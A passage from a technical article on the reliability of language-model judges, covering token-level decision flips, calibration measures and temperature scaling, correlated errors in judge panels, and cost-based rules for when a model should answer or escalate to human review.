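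Du and colleagues also recalculated the last step more precisely wherever the gap was below 0.001. This affected only about 1 percent of tokens but raised the share of identical texts from 41 to 63 percent. Recalculating at every token took longer and reached 60 percent.

A model can produce different text and still reach the same answer. TinyLlama produced identical text in both formats on only 41 of the 100 problems, but reached the same final number on 58. Accuracy can also stay almost the same while many answers change. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 problems in one format and 28 in the other, yet 19 problems changed between right and wrong. For Llama 3.2 3B, a more accurate model, only 2 percent of problems changed this way. Du and colleagues also found that models trained to reason produced identical text less often than ordinary models of the same size, and had more close token choices.

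Compression changes a model more than a switch of format does. Developers compress models by storing their weights with fewer bits or by removing some of them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with the originals, giving both the same preceding text at every token. For small changes, the share of tokens whose top choice flips is roughly

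½ × (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the change in margin).

The density is the share of token choices per unit of log-odds very near a tie. The estimate includes a factor of ½ because only about half the changes reduce the margin. If the density is 0.1 per unit and the average change is 0.2, about 1 percent of the top choices will flip (½ × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01). The same compression will therefore flip more choices on text with more close choices.

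Felicio also found a simple way to estimate the share of top choices that flip without knowing the margins. It uses *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the token probabilities. The share of flipped tokens was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, so if the average is 0.03, about 3 percent of top choices should change. This ratio held for nine kinds of alteration, though it was lower for two models writing code.

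These percentages apply to individual tokens, not to verdicts. If each top choice has an independent 1 percent chance of flipping, a 500-token piece of reasoning will almost certainly contain at least one flip, but the verdict may well stay the same.

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed such changes through to the decision. Five copies of a small Qwen model discussed a health-financing policy for 20 rounds at temperature zero, in a discussion the researchers could replay exactly. They altered the model's internal activations at a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at low-margin tokens, and in none of 2,560 at high-margin tokens. Alterations designed to reduce the margin changed the text 43 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for those designed to increase it.

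Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the altered low-margin discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision differed in three. A close token choice can therefore change the verdict, though it often doesn't. Fifteen selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often it does.

### When perturbation tests add to the model's confidence

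If flips mostly occur at small margins, testing rewordings or other small changes may be unnecessary once we know the margin. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) examined this question for image classifiers. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and scored how stable the classifier's label and confidence were. They then compared how well this score and the classifier's highest softmax probability detected wrong labels.

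The measure of each score is the probability that it ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On clean images, for one group of classifiers, the softmax probability reached 0.876 and the consistency score reached 0.819, even though the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin and on how far the logits move. Among images with similar margins, the amount of movement barely distinguished right from wrong predictions (0.515), so the extra tests added almost no information beyond the margin.

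The tests did help when something had distorted the confidence. Kalita and Singh altered some images slightly to deceive the classifiers. At the smallest alteration, the consistency score reached 0.83 at separating clean images from altered ones, while the softmax probability reached 0.37, which is worse than chance. The consistency score also beat the margin at detecting errors on images with added noise. An attacker who knew about the tests could evade them, but then changed the label less often.

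After a language model reasons, its final-token probability is probably a distorted measure of confidence, so repeated runs and rewordings should add more information than they do for immediate answers. Kalita and Singh's comparison is about detecting errors, but repeated runs and rewordings also have another use. A teacher who wants to know whether a colleague's wording would change the verdict needs to know how far rewording moves the margin.

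The teacher can estimate how far rewording moves the margin without testing rewordings of every new pair. Kalita and Singh devised a *no-flip certificate* that estimates this movement once, from other examples, without using correct answers. The teacher could adapt it to a model that answers immediately. She would try the same ten rewordings on each of 199 pairs of essays and record the largest change in the margin for each pair. Suppose the 190th smallest of these 199 changes is 1.4. The teacher then certifies any new pair whose original margin is above 1.4. If the new pair comes from the same population as the others, the chance that it is certified and still flips under one of the ten rewordings is at most 5 percent.

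The guarantee limits flips as a share of all new pairs, not of the certified pairs alone. If only a tenth of pairs had margins above 1.4, up to half of those could flip and the guarantee would still hold. In Kalita and Singh's 84 tests on image classifiers, the observed rate never exceeded the guaranteed limit. The certificate doesn't cover kinds of rewording that the teacher didn't try.

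## Calibration: why a stable choice need not be a correct one

Vote shares, margins and rewordings help predict whether a verdict will change, but not whether it is right. Suppose a student's proof contains a subtle gap. A language model answers "yes" all 100 times it is asked whether the proof is valid, and 70 of 100 mathematics teachers also miss the gap. The chance that the verdict is correct is zero, even though the chance that another run will repeat it is close to 1 and the chance that a randomly chosen teacher will agree with it is 0.7.

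These three numbers are easy to confuse. If the model answers "yes" with probability p, and a share h of people would also answer "yes", then

- two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²,
- a run agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability ph + (1 − p)(1 − h),
- a run is correct with probability p if the right answer is "yes", and 1 − p if it is "no".

Repeated runs are enough to estimate the first number. The second also requires people's answers, and the third requires the correct one.

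Confident, repeated errors are common on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding that asked models the same questions 50 times each. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time even when more than 80 percent of its answers agreed, and more runs would not have exposed these errors.

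Stability can be a sign that a judge responds too little to content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with two kinds of small edit. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the relevant quality unchanged, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that quality.

Agreement with people is also a poor substitute for correctness. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on both MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

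| Judge | Agreed with people's preferences | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

The two tests use different questions, so the columns are not directly comparable. But Gemini and Llama were within a point of each other on the first test and 30 points apart on the second.

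### How to measure calibration

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. If a model is calibrated, 70 percent of the verdicts it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The confidence may be a token probability, a vote share or a number the model states in words. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts, because a single verdict is either right or wrong.

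Suppose the teacher pairs each of 100 essays with a copy that has added mistakes, so that the better version is known. The model's verdicts fall into three groups.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and these three lie below it, so this model is overconfident.

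*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts. Here it is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 points. Real confidences take many values, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as ten of equal width.

The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always giving 50 percent scores 0.25. The teacher's model scores 0.221. (With more than two options, researchers often add up the squared errors for every option, which gives larger numbers.)

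A low ECE does not make confidence useful. The model was right 67 times out of 100, so if it had reported 67 percent confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the teacher could not have used its confidence to find the doubtful verdicts. The Brier score would still have been 0.221, because the actual model's overconfidence raises its score as much as separating strong cases from weak ones lowers it. Correcting the actual model's three confidence levels to 55, 70 and 80 percent would lower the score to 0.210.

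### Rescaling confidence and moving the tipping point

The usual correction is *temperature scaling*. We take the log-odds m of option A and divide them by a positive number T, which we choose to fit a set of cases with known answers:

m′ = m/T.

With T = 2, the teacher's confidence levels of 60, 80 and 95 percent become 55, 67 and 81 percent, and the ECE falls from 9.5 to 1.4 points. Every verdict stays the same, because dividing m by a positive number cannot change its sign. This is the same formula as for sampling temperature, but here we apply it only to the reported confidence, after the model has chosen.

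A more flexible correction adds an offset:

m′ = m/T + b.

The tipping point is now at m = −bT. With T = 2 and b = −0.5, it moves to m = 1, so cases where the model gave A a probability between 50 and 73 percent become verdicts for B. An offset makes sense if the model has a response bias, such as passing too many weak essays. But it changes verdicts as well as confidence, so we also have to check its effect on accuracy. With three or more options, a single temperature still leaves the top option unchanged, while a separate offset for each option can change the winner.

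Temperature scaling can work well when a model is consistently overconfident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a model trained with human feedback.

### When small edits change accuracy but not confidence

Any correction of this kind assumes that a given confidence level will keep the same meaning. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested this assumption with everyday variations in French spelling. They removed apostrophes or accents, or added typing errors, in questions from seven tasks, changing at most about 10 percent of the words. Six open models answered the original and edited questions.

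Overall, the edits did little harm. With the heavier edits, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 78.4 to 77.1 percent, and its ECE improved slightly, from 6.5 to 6.0 points. But among answers with 40 to 50 percent confidence, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 33.6 percent, while average confidence stayed near 46 percent. The model went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident in this range, so no correction based on confidence alone could be right for both sets of questions.

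This result applies only to close decisions among at least three options, since a leading answer can't otherwise have a probability below one half. This excludes two of the seven tasks. The bin also may not contain the same questions before and after the edits, since an edit can move a question into or out of it. The percentages would fit, for example, 110 original and 134 edited answers, which would make the drop about 2.8 standard errors. That is a large difference, but Yu and colleagues chose it as an illustration from dozens of bins, so its exact size is uncertain.

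Temperatures fitted to the original questions still improved calibration on the edited ones. On heavily edited questions, the ECE fell from 6.0 to 2.6 points for Qwen3-14B and from 16.6 to 3.1 for Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy did not change for either model. A single temperature can therefore correct general overconfidence while leaving errors in a particular range.

### Reading a judge's full distribution of scores

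A judge's top answer leaves out information that its probabilities contain. Suppose a judge scores two essays out of 9. It gives the first essay a 60 percent probability of a 7 and a 40 percent probability of an 8, and the second a 60 percent probability of a 7 and a 40 percent probability of a 6. The top score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang and colleagues found that averaging a judge's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, picked the better text more accurately than taking its most probable answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. When GPT-4o scored each text separately without an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84 to 88 percent.

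Most of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's top scores were tied on 17 percent of the pairs, and the average picked the better text on 72 percent of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking the ties this way adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or about 3.7 percentage points. The average also had a lower squared error, the equivalent of a Brier score here.

Written explanations removed much of this advantage by concentrating the probabilities on one score. Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the judge's average score was used, but by only 1.4 points when its most probable score was used.

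### When people disagree about the answer

Suppose 60 of 100 teachers prefer essay A to essay B. An ideal model would give A a probability of 100 percent when predicting the majority verdict, but 60 percent when predicting the verdict of one randomly chosen teacher. Over many pairs with the same split, a model that always gave 60 percent to the majority's choice would be perfectly calibrated to individual teachers but 40 points underconfident about the majority.

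Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that the majority is the wrong target when people inherently disagree. They propose comparing the model's probabilities with people's answers case by case, including how often people choose each option and how divided they are. The Brier score suits this purpose. If a share h of people choose A, a model that gives A a probability of c can expect a score of

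h(1 − c)² + (1 − h)c²,

which is lowest when c = h. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) applied the idea to ratings of how severe cyberbullying messages were. A correction fitted to the spread of people's labels recovered most of that spread without any retraining of the model.

Even an accurate estimate of h may not show why the teachers split. All 100 may find both verdicts reasonable, or two camps may each think the other is wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes these cases by asking raters to select every reasonable answer instead of forcing them to pick one.

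A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If teachers split 70–30 on every case, two of them agree 58 percent of the time, while a model that always sides with the majority agrees with a random teacher 70 percent of the time. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 model judges with three experts who checked answers against a reference. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts averaged 0.801 with one another. Han and colleagues classed four judges as "super-consistent", including Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813. They note that these judges could be more reliable or could be oversimplifying difficult cases.

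When people barely agree, their average rating is a weak test of a model. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three people, all rating how comprehensive legal analyses were. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09 on a similar scale), but each correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the LLM judges follow a shared pattern of their own. But when people agree this little, the average of three ratings is so noisy that even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only about 0.5.

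Some value choices have no correct answer. If a model supports assisted dying in 58 percent of runs, this doesn't mean that its verdict is 58 percent likely to be right. We can still test whether the 58 percent predicts the model's future answers, or whether it matches the views of a particular group. For the second test, we have to choose the group, and we can't use calibration to make that choice.

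### Errors that unanimous panels share

Asking several different models can reveal errors that one model repeats, but only to the extent that the models make different errors. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation r, the panel provides about as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, barely above the best single judge's 71.8 percent and far below the 94 percent that Kohli estimated for independent judges.

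All nine agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those shared answers were wrong. "Wrong" here means different from the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be answers that a large minority of people also gave.

The errors of stronger models are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

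Mistakes in the answer key could explain much of this. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 percent of pairs, every judge answers those pairs correctly, and each judge errs independently on another 4 percent. Their measured errors would then correlate at about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10 percent of the labels barely affected the correlation for ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors that a few bad labels had little effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which reports Ding's study, mentions a question where every model chose D and the key listed B.

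The risk of unanimous error depends strongly on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models solve each problem separately and gives a formula for the chance that all M members of a panel agree on the same wrong answer:

sᴹ × average of (1 − q)ᴹ.

Here q is the chance that a model solves a given problem, which varies between problems, and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. With only two options, s is 1. Suppose models are wrong 90 percent of the time on a tenth of the questions and 10 percent of the time on the rest, for an average error rate of 18 percent. If their errors were independent, four models would all be wrong on about 0.1 percent of questions. The formula gives 6.6 percent, nearly all of it from the difficult tenth.

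| Problems | Accuracy when all four models agreed |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, up to ten options) | 70.2% |

The GPQA figure is based on few cases, since Liu's percentages imply that the panel agreed on 26 of 198 questions and got six of those wrong. When the panel was wrong, the models tended to apply the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

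### How post-training and reasoning affect calibration

A *base model* has learned only to predict text, and this training encourages calibration. If the model gave 70 percent to answers that were right 60 percent of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that base models therefore become calibrated whenever they can predict, before writing, which answers they are likely to give. In more than 650 tests, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even very small ones.

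Later training often worsens calibration, because rewarding preferred or correct answers doesn't penalise misplaced confidence the way pretraining does. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral 7B and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on people's preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy but raised one measure of calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found up to 13.7 times as many confident errors after such training as before it.

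The effect of written reasoning depends on which confidence we measure. In the earlier example of a model that reasons first, the final token has a probability of 0.99 in every run, but if A is the better essay, only 58 percent of the verdicts are correct. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether the answer it reached is correct.

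In the image models that Welch and colleagues tested, token probability was the best-calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning. With reasoning, agreement among sampled answers was best in 13 of 16.

Vote shares can also be too low. When Nakkiran's base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even with only a modest share of the votes. On harder problems, post-trained models that reasoned were overconfident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered confidence and improved calibration on tasks with several valid solutions. The meaning of a close vote after reasoning therefore depends on the model and task, so we have to check it against known answers for each.

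### Confidence stated in words

Many users ask a model how sure it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that the average confidence stated by a group of models, including the small Gemma 3 4B, was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The worst failures came in close cases, where the token probabilities were spread over several answers but the model still reported high confidence.

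The confidence figures that models state need not behave like probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four answers, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should total 100 percent. Their total averaged between 135 and 243 percent when the answers came from the user, and between 198 and 315 percent when the prompt presented them as the model's own.

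Stated confidence can still separate right answers from wrong ones well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95 percent of the time. When confidence was instead measured by agreement with three further samples, the figure was only 77 to 79 percent, partly because all three samples repeated 6 of the 17 wrong answers. With only 17 errors in total, this comparison is imprecise. A model can also separate answers well while being severely overconfident. For example, a model that reports 99 percent for right answers and 90 percent for wrong ones separates them perfectly.

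A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it can vary like any other answer. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. These changes would have reversed 4 to 9 percent of decisions in a system that accepted answers only at 80 percent confidence or above.

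## When abstaining costs less than committing

A system that acts on a model's verdict only above some level of confidence needs a reason to set that level at 80 percent rather than 60 or 99. The reason comes from costs. Let C be the cost of a wrong verdict and c the cost of a review, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. If the model's verdict is correct with probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)C on average, and escalating costs c. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

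1 − p > c/C.

If a mistake costs 100 and a review costs 5, the model should escalate whenever its confidence is below 95 percent, which corresponds to a margin of 2.9. At 90 percent confidence, acting on the verdict costs 10 on average, twice as much as a review.

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this kind of rule and the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule creates three regions when there are two possible verdicts. In our example, the model picks A if A's probability is above 95 percent, picks B if it is below 5 percent, and escalates in between. We don't need to know whether the probability is 97 or 99.9 percent, since the action is the same. If a review costs more than half as much as a mistake, the model never escalates, because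 the more likely verdict has at most a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

Any scoring scheme for a model that may abstain implies a threshold probability of being right above which the model should answer, even if nobody chose that threshold. *TIAR* (2026) discusses a training scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above one half. To raise the threshold to 95 percent, the scheme would have to give −19 for a wrong answer.

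Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, also charge for needless refusals, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. If a wrong answer costs L and a needless refusal costs R, the model should answer an answerable question when

p ≥ (L − R)/(1 + L).

With L = 19, raising R from 0 to 2 lowers the threshold from 95 to 85 percent.

All these rules require calibrated confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that a constant bias in confidence, upward or downward, raises the expected cost. If a model overstates its confidence by 10 points, a threshold of 95 percent works like one of 85 percent. A verdict with an 86 percent chance of being right then goes through without review, at an average cost of 14 instead of the 5 for review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors,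 and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A model can also be confident about a case unlike anything in its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) therefore distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the answer is unclear, from *novelty rejection*, for unfamiliar cases. Novelty rejection is still needed when the model's margin is large.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

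Suppose the reviewer is right about a particular case with probability h. Escalating then costs c + (1 − h)C, so it is worthwhile only if

h − p > c/C.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this rule for a small model that can pass cases to a larger one. The table applies the rule with C = 100 and c = 5.

| Case | Model right | Reviewer right | Cost of deciding | Cost of escalating |
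|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to both | 97% | 98% | 3 | 7 |
| Fairly clear to the model, clear to the reviewer | 80% | 97% | 20 | 8 |
| Close for the model, clear to the reviewer | 55% | 90% | 45 | 15 |
| Close for both | 55% | 55% | 45 | 50 |

The model cannot distinguish the last two cases, but only the first is worth escalating. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the model's confidence alone is enough to choose the best cases to escalate if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Confidence alone can fail if the reviewer is a specialist who is accurate on only some cases, or if the correct labels are unreliable. Essay grading may have the second problem, since teachers may also disagree about the essays that a model grades differently from run to run.

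A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. If their overall accuracy matched those figures, a model with our costs should escalate when its confidence is below 78 percent in the early morning and below 67 percent in the late morning.

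### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose a model sorts complaints by urgency. Treating an urgent complaint as ordinary carries a loss of 100, and treating an ordinary one as urgent carries a loss of 20. If the model assigns probability q to a complaint being urgent, the expected loss is 100q for calling it ordinary and 20(1 − q) for calling it urgent. These are equal when q = 20/120, or about 17 percent. The threshold is therefore at log-odds of −1.6 instead of zero, and the model should treat a complaint as urgent even when q is only 20 percent.

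In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Suppose refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of the amount. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15 percent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent.

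Suppose a perfect reviewer can check any complaint at a cost of 5. The model should call a complaint ordinary if q is below 5 percent, call it urgent if q is above 75 percent, and escalate in between. Without a review, the average cost is highest at the tipping point of 17 percent, where either verdict costs 16.7. At 50 percent, calling the complaint urgent costs only 10 on average. A review is therefore most useful when the model is 83 percent sure that a complaint is ordinary.

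These calculations assume that the probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another approach, which uses the classifier's error rates at different thresholds to find the two thresholds that give the lowest total cost.

### Whether the closest calls most need a review

Sending a model's closest right-or-wrong judgments to a person makes sense if the model's confidence is calibrated, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. The model's chance of error is then highest at a tie, where it reaches one half.

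In a value choice, however, the loss from a mistake is the difference in value between the two options. So if two holiday destinations would please a traveller almost equally, picking the slightly worse one does almost no harm.

Let Δ be the difference in value, and suppose a single run decides. Under a logistic choice rule with width s, the model picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/s)), so the expected loss is

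Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/s)).

A larger difference increases the loss from a mistake but makes the mistake less likely. To find where the expected loss is greatest, we write x = Δ/s and set the derivative to zero, which gives x = 1 + exp(−x). The solution is x ≈ 1.28.

| Difference in value, Δ | Better option chosen | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.32s | 58% | 0.13s |
| 1s | 73% | 0.27s |
| 1.28s | 78% | 0.28s |
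| 2s | 88% | 0.24s |
| 3s | 95% | 0.14s |
| 5s | 99.3% | 0.03s |

The expected loss is therefore greatest when the model chooses the better option about 78 percent of the time. A 58–42 choice has about the same expected loss as a 95–5 choice. If a perfect review carries a penalty of 0.2s, it is worthwhile only when the model chooses the better option in 63 to 92 percent of runs. If the penalty is more than 0.28s, the review is never worthwhile.

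In the earlier example of a sure $50 against an even chance of a prize, the indifference point was $122 and s was $15.6 of prize money. Noise causes the largest average loss when the prize is about $20 above or below $122, and that loss is equivalent to taking only about $4.30 off the prize.

This result assumes that the fitted scale measures what matters to the people affected. In the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied a willingness to pay HK$264 extra for a harbour view when the rooms were presented in one order, while the estimate for people was HK$771. If the view cost HK$264 extra, the model would be indifferent between the rooms, but a guest who valued the view at HK$771 would lose HK$507 of value if the model booked the room without it.

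The errors must also come from noise rather than response bias. Suppose one option is better by 2s, so the expected loss from noise alone is 0.24s. If the model also has a bias of 3 log-odds towards whichever option comes first, it picks the worse option 73 percent of the time when that option is first. Averaged over both orders, the expected loss is 0.74s, about three times as large.

The calculation keeps s fixed and varies Δ, but a choice can also be close because the noise s is large. With Δ fixed, the expected loss rises towards Δ/2 as s increases, so the closest choices have the largest expected loss. This can happen when the model lacks a fact. Suppose one of two drugs would cure a patient, the other would do nothing, and the model doesn't know which is which. It may choose each drug half the time, just as it would if both worked equally well. But here, half its choices leave the patient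 uncured.

### Ties that still call for escalation

An irreversible choice can be worth delaying even if the options look equal. Suppose a museum must destroy one of two damaged paintings, and a report next month will show which one is worth 100 more than the other. For now, each is equally likely to be the more valuable one. Destroying either now has an expected loss of 50, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than 50. If the museum only had to put one painting in storage, it could swap them next month and lose very little.

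Options that are hard to compare are another exception. If a model's choices split evenly between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, the difference may still be large, and the person may care which one the model picks. It's best to ask the person who will live with the result, since an outside expert may have no better way to weigh the two careers.

Consistency can also matter more than the loss in any single case. Suppose a council receives 1,000 appeals with the same relevant facts, and its model grants each with probability one half. About 500 people will receive something that others in the same position do not, even if each verdict is defensible on its own. If the model escalates once, a person can prevent this with a single review that sets a rule for all 1,000 appeals.

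When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked six language models which group a self-driving car should save, the models escalated 68 to 100 percent of the cases. The researchers consider this appropriate because such moral dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. But the models had to predict people's recorded choices, and they were right only 61 to 70 percent of the time even with a statistical hint. If a wrong prediction were four times as bad as escalating, a model following the cost rule would escalate whenever its confidence was below 75 percent. Ordinary uncertainty about what people chose could therefore justify most of the escalations, so they don't show that the models recognised a tie in value.

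### More runs, more information, a fixed rule or a lottery

More runs show which option the model tends to choose, but they are least useful when the options are nearly equal in value. For a small margin m, getting a reliable majority takes about 11/m² runs and avoids an expected loss of only about ms/2. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs and halves the benefit, so the benefit per run falls to one eighth.

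We usually don't know the margin in advance, so the first few runs may still be worthwhile. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) argue that people whose estimates of value improve with thought should spend less time on a choice when the options differ greatly in value. But in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, Oud and colleagues (2016) found that their subjects spent too long on choices between nearly equal options, and allocated their time better when the experimenters cut off slow decisions.

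Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, show how both can be true. If a chooser doesn't know how large the difference is, it could still be large when a little evidence is evenly split, but an even split after a lot of evidence suggests that it is small, so it is better to stop. The lead required for stopping should therefore shrink as evidence accumulates. For value choices, this rule improves on a sequential test that always requires a lead of eight votes.

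More information helps when the model lacks a fact, such as which drug works, but it may not help when the model already has evidence pointing both ways. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The prompt told the judges when to answer "conflicting", but they still declared 21 to 48 percent of the claims supported or refuted. They already had the evidence on both sides, so searching for more would not have addressed the problem.

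A confidence threshold would not have caught most of these errors either. In an earlier panel of three judges, average confidence was 0.90 when the panel wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly took a side on other claims. Asking in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways worked better for some judges. Of the four judges Xu asked, two answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had taken a side, compared with 8 and 12 percent of the claims they had correctly judged supported or refuted. The other two answered yes for only a little over half of the claims they had labelled "conflicting", so Xu did not rely on their answers. A system could use this question to decide what to escalate, but only after checking that its judge answers it reliably.

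A fixed tie-break, such as choosing the cheaper option or the earlier application, takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time. It works well for choices such as that between two equally good hotel rooms. Setting the temperature to zero also makes the choice more repeatable, but the result may then depend on incidental wording or order, which nobody would defend as a rule.

Fixed rules are harder to justify when people compete for something scarce, because the same people may lose every time. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, note that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring. Suppose five employers each interview half of the same group of equally qualified applicants. If they all use the same fixed rule, half the applicants get no interviews, but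 if each employer holds its own lottery, only about 3 percent get none.

Jain and colleagues base their case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. Broome also argues that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have a chance, so the lottery should give better odds to people with stronger claims. In one version, each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Three people with claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would have chances of 45, 40 and 15 percent.

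This formula is the same as Luce's ratio rule, but sampling a verdict from a language model is a poor substitute for an open lottery. The model's probabilities also depend on temperature, wording and order, and the people affected may mistake a random result for a judgment of merit. In an open lottery, they can know the weights in advance and check the draw. Lotteries suit only cases where several people have a claim to the same good. If a model is evenly split over whether a proof is valid, drawing lots would not make the verdict more accurate or fairer.

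## Tested methods for abstaining and escalating

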